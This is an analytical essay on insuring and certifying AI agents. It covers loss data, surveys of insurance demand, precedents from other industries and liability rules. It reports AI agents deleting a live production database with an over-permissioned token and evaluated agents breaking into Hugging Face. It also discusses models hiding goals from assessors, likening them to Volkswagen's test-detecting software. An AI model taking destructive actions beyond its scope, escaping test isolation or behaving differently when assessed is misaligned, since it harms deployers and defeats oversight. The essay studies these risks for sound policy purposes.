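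The deletion took nine seconds. Cursor's agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing. It found a token that Crane had created to manage web addresses without knowing that the token could also delete live data. According to Railway's side of the story, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, customers who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted it at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface.

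Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit what a token could do, which could affect who pays. Crane says Railway offered no way to do this. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest route produced one with more access than the work required. If a narrower token was available, Railway could argue that PocketOS had been careless, and PocketOS could reply that Railway's design led customers to the dangerous choice. Crane also blames Cursor, which advertised protection against destructive actions. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the accident.

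Insurance might not have covered PocketOS's own loss. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that cyber policies are written for intrusions. PocketOS's own agent used a valid token, so a cyber policy might not have been triggered. Cover for "system failure" might have applied, depending on its definition. Cowbell's policy for small firms, on sale from January 2027, fits this incident better because its trigger includes an agent that exceeds its authorised scope. If the rental firms sued PocketOS, it would most naturally claim on its errors and omissions policy.

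An assessor who examined only Cursor's agent could have missed the problem, because the damage also depended on Crane's files and Railway's systems. An underwriter who examined PocketOS could have listed every credential the agent could reach and what each one allowed, and asked whether any backup would survive if the main volume were lost. A tester could also leave a token with excessive permissions on a dummy system, give the agent a login problem, and count how often it used the token.

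Neither check requires knowing the agent's goal. In its "confession", the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That is consistent with a simple mistake, though the explanation has the same weakness as the one Replit's agent gave.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Unlike PocketOS, Hugging Face therefore suffered the kind of intrusion that a typical cyber policy covers, but OpenAI's cover was less certain.

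The agents were under evaluation and OpenAI had not sold them to a customer, so no deployer could claim under a warranty, and a certificate for a commercial agent would not have applied. The loss came from testing, which insurers and certifiers rely on to prevent losses. An insurer that covers a model provider or testing firm therefore needs to examine how well the company isolates its tests from the internet.

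The break-in shows that the agents crossed a boundary, but not that they had a lasting goal of their own. An agent might attack an outside system to do better on the test it has been given, which would be a serious failure to respect limits but would not require a hidden goal. Claims that the agents wanted to be free, or meant to harm Hugging Face, are speculation unless the agents' logs or messages support them.

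### Claims and lawsuits

A paid or disputed claim gives an insurer details that most incident reports lack, including the verified loss, the deductible and the disputed policy wording. Munich Re has paid out under cover written for AI, for the fraud-detection model that failed during Covid, but the payments were small and the model was not an agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine, cyber insurers and their customers needed a decade of claims to settle what their policy wording meant, and AI wording is only in its second year.

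An insurer needs many claims to set prices from claims alone. If claims occur independently, an actuary who wants 90 percent confidence that an estimated frequency is within 5 percent of the true one needs (1.645 ÷ 0.05)², or about 1,082 claims. An insurer that has seen four in a year can conclude only that the expected number is probably between one and ten. A premium based on four claims could be almost four times what the insurer needs, or less than half. Proposals to price from test results are therefore very important, despite their weaknesses.

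Claims data also exclude accidents that someone else puts right. Replit promised a refund and Railway restored the data, so insurers may have recorded no loss from either accident. Yet both could have been much worse if the data had been permanently lost.

Lawsuits are easier to count, but the totals depend heavily on how an AI lawsuit is defined. Trout and colleagues report that US consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140 percent from 2024. For a separate analysis, they took 415 entries from a George Washington University database and removed duplicates and cases about other kinds of AI, which left 173 suits from 2023 to 2025.

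A suit is also an allegation, and the amount demanded may be far above the eventual award. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for more than $110 million. Google's AI search summaries had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts as a result and that it lost $25 million in sales in 2024.

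The same article groups this case with the engineering firm Arup, which lost £20 million when employees approved a transfer during a video call with deepfake copies of their colleagues. The article says that no human decision came between the AI and the loss in any of its cases, but Arup's employees approved the payment, and criminals were operating the AI. Arup's loss is useful for pricing insurance against fraud, but not for estimating how often a company's own agent goes wrong.

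### Incidents compared with usage

A rising number of incidents may mean only that more people are using AI. Road-safety researchers handle the same problem by dividing deaths by miles driven. Trout and colleagues tried something similar, using an analysis by AIUC, which sells audits and insurance for agents.

One index measures AI incidents and another measures AI usage, with both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages media-reported incidents, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about harmful content and banned accounts. The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily messages, the volume of text that models process, and companies' spending on models. Company spending counts twice, to balance the consumer figures.

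| | 2023 | 2025 | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 1 | 3.77 | +94 percent |
| Usage index | 1 | 19.26 | +339 percent |
| Incidents per unit of usage | 1 | 0.196 | −56 percent |

Trout and colleagues round the annual growth rates to 100 percent for incidents and 350 percent for usage. At those rates, incidents double each year and usage multiplies by 4.5. Over two years, incidents multiply by 4 and usage by about 20, so incidents per unit of usage fall by about 80 percent.

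The fall in the ratio does not depend on any one source. When Trout and colleagues left out one data series at a time, the 2025 ratio was between 11.2 and 30.9 percent of its 2023 level. When they left out two, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception left out both media reports and lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own disclosures, which are incomplete for 2023.

Most of the sources share a bias that these checks cannot correct. Trout and colleagues suspect that the media report a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine, and they note that companies have reasons to keep failures quiet. If the share of incidents made public had fallen from 10 percent to 2 percent, that alone would explain the whole decline, and AI would be no safer per use than before.

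A comparison within one company shows much less improvement than the combined index. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by only about 12 percent. Better detection may have increased the number of actions and reports, but this comparison at least uses the same company's product on both sides.

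The index also measures little of what an insurer of business agents needs to know. Banned accounts and reports of child abuse material reflect misuse by people, which is often stopped before it causes harm. Most of the usage data come from consumers, and newer models process more text per task because they write out long reasoning first. Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They say three yearly data points cannot establish a statistically significant trend, and they claim only that usage is growing much faster than recorded incidents.

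Recorded incidents still almost quadrupled, so claims may not fall even if the ratio is right. A policyholder whose usage and error rate followed the index would have 3.77 times as many incidents in 2025 as in 2023. An insurer that priced by headcount could miss the increase.

### Larger losses

The expected loss per use is the number of incidents per use multiplied by the average cost of an incident. If incidents per use fell to 0.196 of their earlier level while the average cost rose to 5.1 times its earlier level, the two changes would cancel out. An insurer therefore needs to know how the average cost is changing before it can conclude that agents are cheaper to insure.

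Trout and colleagues think that the largest losses are growing. They contrast Air Canada's refund with Wolf River's suit and a growing number of wrongful-death cases against AI companies. They estimate that the wrongful-death cases could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. They also cite experiments in which models' capabilities improved faster than their reliability. Losses would then grow because companies give more important work to agents that still fail unpredictably.

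It is plausible that AI incidents are becoming more expensive, but a few famous cases are not enough to show it. Air Canada's case became known for its legal argument, and nobody has shown that it was the costliest AI error of its time. The later amounts are demands and estimates, while Air Canada's is an award. The largest loss also tends to grow with the number of incidents, even if the typical incident costs no more. To show that incidents are becoming more expensive, researchers would need verified costs for a representative sample from each year.

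A single large loss would probably not threaten the industry. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by aicentral, says insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. He worries more about a model failure that produces thousands of claims at once, which did not happen in any of the four cases.

### Errors and gaps in the record

Incident databases can exaggerate the losses in the cases they include. AI software wrote the summaries for two entries in a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered his data. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports "significant data loss", although it is dated the day Crane announced the recovery. An insurer that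 based its loss estimates on such entries would overstate the cost of a deleted database.

Omissions from the record are harder to correct. PocketOS's customers noticed the accident within a day because their bookings had disappeared. Air Canada's error became public because one passenger kept a screenshot and was still pursuing a C$880 claim 15 months later. Other passengers who received the same answer may have accepted the refusal and said nothing.

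Researchers can sometimes use the overlap between two databases to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose one database contains 100 incidents, another contains 80, and 40 appear in both. The second database contains 40 percent of the incidents in the first. If it contains the same share of all incidents, the total is 80 ÷ 0.4, or 200. The two databases together contain 140, so 60 are missing. But this works only if the databases are independent. Databases that rely on news coverage tend to include the same famous cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

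Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers pool their incident data and that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents. They also propose an anonymous, voluntary reporting system at the US standards institute NIST, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Antitrust exemptions already allow insurers to share loss data, but insurers do not always use them. Pooling would reveal incidents that companies keep private.

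A record of incidents and claims would not reveal harm that nobody has noticed, such as a refund agent favouring customers who leave good reviews. Random checks of completed work could find such losses even if the retailer had received no complaints. If a checker examined 2,000 refunds and found 10 improper ones, the true rate would probably lie between about 0.24 and 0.92 percent, or 2,400 to 9,200 improper payments per million refunds. But the checker would still have to recognise improper refunds that look reasonable when viewed individually.

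## What surveys and sales figures show about demand

A retailer will pay for random checks of its agent's refunds, or for insurance against bad ones, only if it thinks the losses are worth worrying about. Trout and colleagues cite four surveys as evidence of how businesses and insurers see AI risk, and argue that businesses want cover that insurers are not ready to provide. Insurers' associations ran two and consulting firms ran the other two. All four surveys took place before the PocketOS and Hugging Face incidents of 2026, so respondents' views may have changed.

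### What insurance buyers say they want

The most quoted figure comes from a February 2025 online survey by the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance and reinsurance companies. The survey covered 600 people, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports that more than 90 percent would value insurance against the risks of generative AI, and that over two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums to get it.

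To take part, respondents had to understand generative AI, use it in their organisation, have a say in the organisation's insurance decisions, and have bought or renewed a policy in the past three years. The 90 percent therefore describes companies that already use generative AI and buy insurance, not businesses in general. The questions were also about generative AI as a whole, not agents in particular.

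The Geneva Association's press release *Nine in ten businesses show interest in insurance cover for Gen AI* (2025) reports "interest", which is weaker than an intention to buy. The nine-in-ten figure appears to come from a question about which generative AI risks respondents wanted their insurance to cover. They could choose from six risks, or answer "not sure" or "none of the above". If so, anyone who chose at least one risk would count as interested, without having seen a policy or a price.

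Respondents also said how much extra they would pay, as a share of their organisation's current insurance costs. As printed, the question mentions no limit, deductible or exclusion, so respondents were pricing a product without knowing its terms. Jia and colleagues call the answers "surprisingly high" and advise caution.

A company can truthfully say it would pay 10 percent more for insurance and still turn down a policy. In the pricing example, the policy for the retailer's refund agent needed a premium of at least $446,000 to cover expected claims. A 10 percent increase would cover that premium only if the retailer already spent at least $4.46 million a year on insurance. If it spent $1 million, the increase would be only $100,000.

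More than 60 percent of firms with over 50 employees believed that their current policies already covered generative AI risks. Jia and colleagues count this belief as a sign of demand, but a company that thinks it is covered has less reason to buy more. Over 70 percent of the same firms said they would pay at least 10 percent extra, so at least 30 percent said they would pay more for cover they think they already have. Some may have policies that never mention AI and want explicit wording. Others may have agreed with whatever the survey suggested.

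Many who think they are covered may be mistaken. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) tells insurance brokers that AI exclusions are spreading and that most clients have not checked their policies. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputed claims. Demand could therefore rise quickly after a few well-publicised refusals to pay.

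Fewer than 40 percent of the smallest firms surveyed said they would pay at least 10 percent more, probably because they are more sensitive to cost and think they have less at stake. Firms that had suffered severe AI failures wanted insurance more, but frequent minor failures did not necessarily increase demand. Buyers seem to want protection from rare, large losses, which are the hardest for an insurer to price from test results.

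### Slow adoption and immature governance

Trout and colleagues write that some 60 percent of business leaders have slowed their adoption of AI because they fear errors. Their source is *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (Apotheker, 2026), but the figure there is for chief executives only, 60 percent of whom "intentionally slowed implementation due to concerns over potential errors and malfunctions". Apotheker is a partner and the chief marketing officer at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on adopting AI.

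BCG surveyed 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 chief executives, mostly at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Its slides, *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), do not include the 60 percent finding or the question behind it. Without the question, readers cannot tell whether chief executives who delayed one project by a month were counted the same as those who halted a whole programme.

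The slides do show that companies are still spending on AI despite their fear of errors. Respondents expected to double their AI investment in 2026, from about 0.8 to 1.7 percent of revenue, and 94 percent planned to keep investing even if the year's projects did not pay off.

Trout and colleagues think there is a connection between so many leaders slowing down and so many insurance buyers wanting cover. But different people answered the two surveys, and neither set of published results shows whether insurance would have persuaded anyone to go faster. A retailer worried about its refund agent could reduce its losses without insurance by waiting for a more reliable model, lowering the agent's spending limit, or having a person approve large refunds.

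Companies' caution about agents also limits their current exposure to losses. *Business leaders still don't trust AI agents, Harvard survey shows* (Kulp, 2025) reports on a survey by Harvard Business Review and Workato, which sells software for connecting business systems. The survey found that agents were not in charge of core business functions. A company that lets an agent draft reports but not send payments has little to insure yet.

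The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025 for *The State of AI in the Enterprise*. Half worked in IT and half in other parts of the business. Deloitte found that 74 percent of companies planned to deploy agentic AI within two years, but only 21 percent had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte sells help with such governance. It also aimed to study organisations "on the leading edge of AI", so the share with a mature model may be even lower among ordinary companies.

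Some of the other 79 percent may have had no agents to govern, so the 21 percent figure does not show that they were all running agents without proper controls. The effect of immature governance on demand is also unclear. A company without its own experts might rely on an outside certificate, or it might have nobody who knows to ask for one.

### What underwriters think of their customers

Insurers can create demand for certification by refusing to cover agents that lack it, but they have little reason to if they think their customers are already managing the risk.

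The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting firms at Lloyd's, sent its members a 31-question survey in April 2025 and collected 144 responses, 94 percent of them from underwriters. Members chose from 65 scenarios in which AI causes a loss and said how well policyholders were managing the risk. The association announced the results in January 2026 in *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines*.

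| Policyholders' risk management is | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Adequate to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in most cases | 45 percent |
| Adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss | 37 percent |
| Inadequate | 18 percent |

Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. That figure matches only the first row. The two "adequate" answers together account for 82 percent.

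These opinions rest on little information. Many respondents found the questions difficult, because underwriters often do not know whether a customer uses AI and have few claims to learn from. The association published results for only four scenarios, each with between 6 and 19 responses. In the scenario where an AI malfunction takes a company's systems offline, the percentages are consistent with eight responses, so the 12.5 percent who called risk management inadequate were probably one person.

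In the scenario where AI gives a client wrong advice, 89 percent of respondents thought that risk management was adequate, though a third did not know whether policyholders were testing their AI properly. More than half thought such a loss could use up the policy limit. The high confidence in risk management suggests that few felt an urgent need for test reports, even though underwriters who expect large losses and cannot tell whether customers test their systems seem to have good reason to ask for them.

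Trout and colleagues see a significant disconnect between the underwriters' confidence and Deloitte's 21 percent. The comparison is suggestive, but the underwriters were judging AI of every kind, including self-driving cars, while Deloitte asked about autonomous agents. A company could also manage a simple chatbot adequately without having a mature system for governing agents. For a better comparison, researchers could ask companies and their insurers the same question about those companies.

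### Sales, certificates and contract requirements

A premium, a certificate or a contract clause is better evidence of demand than a survey answer, because each requires somebody to spend money or give up bargaining power. The survey results above don't include counts of any of these.

Trout and colleagues recommend that US state regulators and the Council of Lloyd's encourage or require insurers to report on their AI business. Insurers could report the number of policies in force, the premiums written, and the loss ratio (the share of premiums that goes to pay claims). The recommendation suggests regulators do not yet collect these figures routinely. Without them, nobody can say how many of the nine in ten companies that were interested went on to buy a policy.

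The closest substitute is Trout and colleagues' estimate that silent cover makes up more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents. The estimate includes only risk that insurers already carry, so it leaves out companies with no insurance. Still, it suggests that most insured companies had not bought the explicit cover they said they wanted in the survey.

In a contribution to Jia and colleagues' report on the Japanese market, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine writes that demand is still limited. Some firms may avoid high-risk uses of generative AI even if insurance is available, preferring to see what their peers do first. Asaka says this has slowed the development of new products.

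Even complete sales figures would be an imperfect measure of demand. The survey's respondents most often wanted AI risks added to their cyber insurance, while just over 40 percent saw a place for standalone AI insurance. An insurer that adds AI to a cyber policy may not charge for it separately, and a count of standalone policies would miss the customer who bought it. Counting every cyber policy that mentions AI would overstate demand, because some of them have a low sublimit for AI losses.

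Certificates are difficult to interpret for similar reasons. ElevenLabs and Cursor have both obtained certification under AIUC-1, which shows that some vendors find it worthwhile. But a few well-known names are not enough to estimate how many agents hold a certificate, or to tell whether customers asked for it. Renewals would be more informative than first certificates, because a vendor that pays again after 12 months has had time to see whether the certificate helped it win business. AIUC launched the standard only in 2025, so there has been little time for renewals.

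Requirements in purchasing contracts would be the strongest evidence of demand. Armilla AI's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* claims that large companies increasingly require vendors to prove they have AI insurance before buying from them. Armilla sells that insurance and gives no figures to support the claim. The same page cites the Geneva Association's nine-in-ten figure as a reason to buy insurance.

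Armilla's claim is plausible because a vendor's technology errors and omissions policy typically excludes liabilities that the vendor took on only by contract. Suppose the retailer will buy the refund agent only if the vendor promises to cover up to $1 million in mistaken refunds. The vendor would have to back that promise with its own money or buy an AI policy. If the vendor bought the policy, the retailer's bargaining power would have led to a sale even though the retailer bought no insurance. A researcher could measure how common this is by collecting a few hundred purchasing contracts for agents and counting how many require insurance or a certificate.

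### What buyers fear

The surveys are more useful for learning which failures worry companies. Both the insurance buyers and BCG's executives put cybersecurity first.

| Respondents | Question | Most common answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance buyers (Jia and colleagues) | Which generative AI risks do you want your insurance to cover? | Cybersecurity (over 50 percent), liability to customers and suppliers, disruption to operations |
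| Insurance buyers (Jia and colleagues) | Which failures have you experienced or heard of at your organisation? | Inaccurate or misleading information (34.7 percent), trouble fitting AI into existing systems (29.8 percent), inconsistent responses (28.7 percent) |
| Executives (BCG) | Which three AI risks concern you most? | Privacy and cybersecurity (53 percent), lack of control or understanding of AI decisions (41 percent), regulation (39 percent), technological failure (38 percent) |

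Neither of Jia and colleagues' lists includes deception or a hidden goal. The Lloyd's Market Association's four published scenarios involve wrong advice, defective products, a car accident and system downtime. BCG's "lack of control or understanding of AI decisions" is the closest to these risks, and the share of executives who chose it fell seven percentage points from the previous year. But an executive concerned about unexplained loan refusals could choose that answer without having considered that a model might be pursuing a goal of its own.

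Respondents can choose only from the answers they see, so buyers may be concerned about hidden goals even if these results don't show it. But a vendor or insurer reading the surveys would learn that customers want protection from leaks, errors and lawsuits, which AIUC-1 and the new policies already concentrate on. With $100,000 to spend on assessment, the refund agent's vendor will probably win more customers by testing for data leaks than by paying for an audit of the model's goals.

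The market can address a danger that buyers don't understand if buyers let the insurer decide what to test. The insurer would then need a financial reason to look for hidden goals. In the earlier example, a clean result from the best test cut the charge for that risk by about $289,000. An insurer that offered the retailer this saving would create demand for the test, even if the retailer had never heard of hidden goals. But the published pricing methods don't include a charge for this risk that an insurer could discount.

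A survey could measure direct demand by asking buyers how much more they would pay for a refund agent that an outside team has audited for hidden goals than for an unaudited one that makes equally few errors. Their answers would probably overstate what companies would spend, as answers about insurance seem to do. But if buyers said they would pay nothing extra, vendors would have little commercial reason to commission the audit.

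## Whether insurance and certification changed behaviour in other industries

Companies that would not otherwise pay for an audit may get one if their insurers require it. In a Cato Institute article, a shorter version of their 2012 paper *Outsourcing Regulation*, law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue give two reasons an insurer might do so. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer bears the covered losses, so it gains from every accident the customer avoids. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can also take customers from its rivals by requiring the precaution and cutting the premium by more than it costs.

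### The theory and its critics

An insurer can inspect a business before covering it, teach it safer methods, charge it more if it is careless, and refuse to pay if it lied on its application. Prices can work better than fixed rules because customers differ. If human approval of a retailer's large refunds would save the insurer $40,000 a year in claims, the insurer can offer the retailer a discount of that amount, and the retailer will accept if the reviewers cost less. A regulator writing a fixed rule would have to decide whether every retailer needs reviewers.

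Insurers can also encourage precautions that protect people other than the buyer. Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of Lojack, a transmitter that helps owners recover stolen cars. Lojack also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, but the buyer gains nothing from that, so too few people buy one. An insurer that covers many of those other cars does gain, and auto insurers often take 20 percent off the premium for cars with Lojack.

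Insurance also creates moral hazard, which means that people take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent harm outweigh this effect. AIUC, Trout's employer, did not fund the paper. Suppose a retailer's AI agent would make 100 improper refunds a year if the retailer were uninsured, and 130 if it were insured and took less care. If the insurer's conditions reduce that to 90, insurance has reduced harm. If they reduce it only to 115, the insurer can truthfully say it prevented 15 improper refunds, but there are still 15 more than there would be without insurance.

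Trout cites a 2022 critique of the theory by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. They accept that insurers try to limit moral hazard, but they think the theory's supporters exaggerate how much insurers do beyond that. Their examples include insurers that charged too little to gain market share and insurers that failed to coordinate with one another. Competition can therefore weaken safety as well as improve it, because a customer who dislikes an insurer's demands can choose one that asks for less.

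In other cases, insurers encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information. A liability insurer pays what its customer legally owes, which may be less than the harm the customer caused. It can save $1 million by preventing an accident or by keeping an investigator's report out of court. Trout and colleagues acknowledge evidence of this in cyber insurance, where companies have suppressed investigators' findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

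Trout accepts that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but he expects it to have little effect on small risks and on accidents that harm a product's own customers, because market pressure already discourages those. A retailer will stop using an agent that keeps sending wrong refunds even if no insurer tells it to. He sees the most potential for insurance to reduce catastrophes that harm people outside the transaction, which are also the losses that private insurers are least able to cover.

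### Four industries

Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 because electrical equipment was causing fires. UL wrote standards, tested products against them and certified those that passed. Insurers and retailers came to expect the UL mark, and electrical codes later required certified products for some uses. A manufacturer that ignored the standard then risked losing buyers, breaking the code and paying more for insurance.

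Trout and colleagues measure the benefit using a more recent device, the arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. UL introduced a standard for it in 1996, and the US electrical code required it from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27 percent, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. But wiring and appliances changed in many other ways over those years, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the standard. The figures are even weaker evidence about the effect of insurance, since insurers no longer fund UL.

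After anaesthetists' malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to study claims that insurers had closed. They used the results to develop safer practices, and anaesthetists who adopted them paid 15 to 25 percent less for insurance. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s.

Trout and colleagues report that the project is widely regarded as a major cause of this decline. But there was no comparison group, and hospitals also adopted better monitors, including pulse oximeters, which continuously measure the oxygen in a patient's blood. The project may have led to some of that adoption, because the claims showed which injuries better monitoring could have prevented. Comparing death rates before and after the project therefore cannot separate its effect from that of the monitors.

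The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage also fell, from 56 to 32 percent. This is weaker evidence than the death rate. If 56 of 100 claims were severe and patients then filed 75 more for minor injuries, the severe share would fall to 32 percent with no fewer deaths or brain injuries.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring rare disasters. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US operators realised they had not insured much of the possible damage to their own plants. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which accredits operators and organises peer inspections. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders), supports this work. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers' premiums can differ by up to about 40 percent depending on engineers' safety reports, and that serious incidents, such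 as partial core melts, have declined sharply. The government also tightened its own regulation after the accident, so the decline cannot be attributed to the mutual alone.

Nuclear insurers also priced the risk well with very little data. They estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report from the period estimated once in 20,000. For 100 reactors, that is one incident every four years versus one every 200. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude. This is encouraging for anyone trying to price AI disasters, but engineers know which pumps and valves have to fail before a reactor core melts, and nobody can map a language model's goals in the same way.

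In cyber insurance, competition between insurers weakened their influence on customers' behaviour. Insurers long relied on yearly questionnaires, and the answers were sometimes wrong and soon out of date. When insurers were competing hard for business, they had little power to demand precautions such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Trout and colleagues think insurers might have reduced the surge of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021 by insisting on this precaution earlier. Insurance can also give criminals more reason to attack a company if the insurer will pay the ransom.

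Trout and colleagues believe that the better cyber insurers reduce losses. They compare the quarter of insurers with the lowest loss ratios to the quarter with the highest. The gap between the two groups grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, which they attribute to the best insurers' discipline. But sorting insurers by loss ratio would produce a gap even if they differed only in luck, and a bad year would widen it.

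A survey of German businesses is more persuasive. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70 percent among insured businesses and by 250 percent across the economy. But insurers may simply have accepted the more careful companies, which would make their portfolios safer without making any company safer. Such selection could do more to improve safety with AI agents, if buyers refused to use the agents that insurers had rejected.

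### Dishonest reports and deceptive machines

An insurer's demands achieve little if the assessor hides what it finds. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to have their pollution audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and co-authors (2013) randomly selected some plants for a new system. Each of these plants was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements.

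Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new system they reported more truthfully, and the plants responded by polluting less. Because the plants were chosen at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the four industries provides. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show whether independent payment would have been enough without the repeated measurements.

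AI certifiers could copy Gujarat's audit system, since AI vendors now choose and pay their auditors. A shared fund could pay them instead, and a second firm could retest a random sample of agents. That should make reports on error rates and missing safeguards more honest. But Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure chimney emissions and only needed a reason to report them truthfully. Assessors who have no reliable way to detect an AI agent's hidden goal will report that there is none, even if they are honest.

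Kovařík and colleagues recount that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily switched the cars to a cleaner mode. Even a laboratory with no conflict of interest would have recorded a good result. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between test and road emissions by measuring the exhaust while the cars drove on ordinary roads.

| Case | Source of the harm | Why an assessor might miss it |
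|---|---|---|
| Electrical equipment | Faulty design | The laboratory did not test the right conditions |
| Anaesthesia | Mistakes and poor monitoring | One hospital saw too few deaths to notice a pattern |
| Nuclear power | Equipment failures and operators' errors | Serious accidents were rare |
| Cyber insurance | Outside attackers | Security changed after the questionnaire |
| Gujarat | Pollution that auditors could measure | The auditor had a reason to misreport it |
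| Volkswagen | Software that recognised tests | The car behaved well whenever it detected a test |

Only Volkswagen's case closely resembles an agent that hides a goal during assessment. Repeating the same kind of test does not help in either case. The road measurements worked because the software had no sign of a test, and random audits of an agent's completed work might work for the same reason. Even such checks can fail if the behaviour starts later. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges in testing. A software update later made the printers reject those cartridges, but only after several months, which made the change harder to detect.

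The comparison with Volkswagen fails if a model picks up a hidden goal in training, because the company may not know about it. People wrote Volkswagen's software on purpose, so investigators could question engineers and read the code, and the threat of punishment could deter other carmakers. With a hidden goal, there may be no one to question and no line of code to find. Punishment cannot deter a company from concealing something it does not know about, although it can give the company a reason to look.

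### How far a premium reaches

Anaesthetists and nuclear operators paid the premiums and could reduce the danger themselves, by changing how they monitored patients or by repairing their reactors. For an AI agent, the deployer or agent vendor pays the premium and can limit what the agent does, but cannot change how the provider trained the model. For example, AIUC advises financial institutions to reassess an agent when its underlying model changes. An institution that dislikes the result can restrict the agent or stop using it, but it cannot fix the model.

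Ben-Shahar and Logue describe a similar problem with consumer products. If manufacturers owe nothing for the injuries their products cause, the victims' health insurers pay. Those insurers do not ask which products their customers use, so they put no pressure on the makers of dangerous ones. Liability insurers, who pay when manufacturers are liable, do examine how each product is designed and made. Model providers' standard contracts contain disclaimers and low liability caps, which leave AI closer to the situation where manufacturers owe nothing.

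Premiums could still influence providers indirectly if deployers switched to models that were cheaper to insure. In the earlier example, a clean result from the best test cut the $500,000 charge for a hidden goal by about $289,000. But if the policy has a $5 million limit, the insurer bears only a tenth of the $50 million loss. The charge is then $50,000, and the clean result saves the retailer about $29,000.

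That saving could still matter to a retailer that pays $60,000 a year for its model. Together, 1,000 such retailers would save $29 million a year, and the provider would need only one audit for each version of the model. With those figures, a provider could profit from paying for a thorough audit and advertising the result.

Several things currently prevent this. The published pricing methods include no charge for failures of the upstream model, so insurers have nothing to discount. If a policy excludes those failures, as Trout and colleagues recommend, the charge would be zero even if the insurer could calculate it. Certification does not fill the gap, because AIUC-1 has no controls for the model providers themselves. Deployers also need another provider to switch to, and they gain nothing by switching if no provider has a credible test result.

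### Making model providers pay

Under a negligence rule, a company that trains a model and uses the best available tests may owe nothing when those tests miss a hidden goal, so it has little reason to develop better ones. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm anyway, so both the company and its insurer would gain from research that made hidden goals easier to find. Trout and colleagues discuss strict liability for certain catastrophic harms, similar to the rules for nuclear power. Trout also favours making one party exclusively liable, so that insurers focus on the technology instead of arguing about who is to blame.

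Liability has less effect when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, but if the provider has only $100 billion in assets, its expected liability is $10 million. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because it can ignore any damages beyond its assets.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's co-authors, would use punitive damages to close this gap. When a smaller accident could have become a catastrophe, a court would make the company pay for the risk it took as well as the harm it caused. In the example, if such an accident had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, punitive damages of $9 billion would add the missing $90 million of expected liability. The provider could pay that amount, so it would have to take the larger risk into account before releasing the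 model.

But the court would have to estimate how likely the disaster was and how large it would have been. If it thought the near miss was ten times less dangerous, the damages would be far lower. Trout and colleagues note that scholars disagree about punitive damages, and that limiting or banning them would make liability easier to insure. A near miss caused by a hidden goal would also have no effect unless somebody recognised it as a near miss.

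### A mutual for model developers

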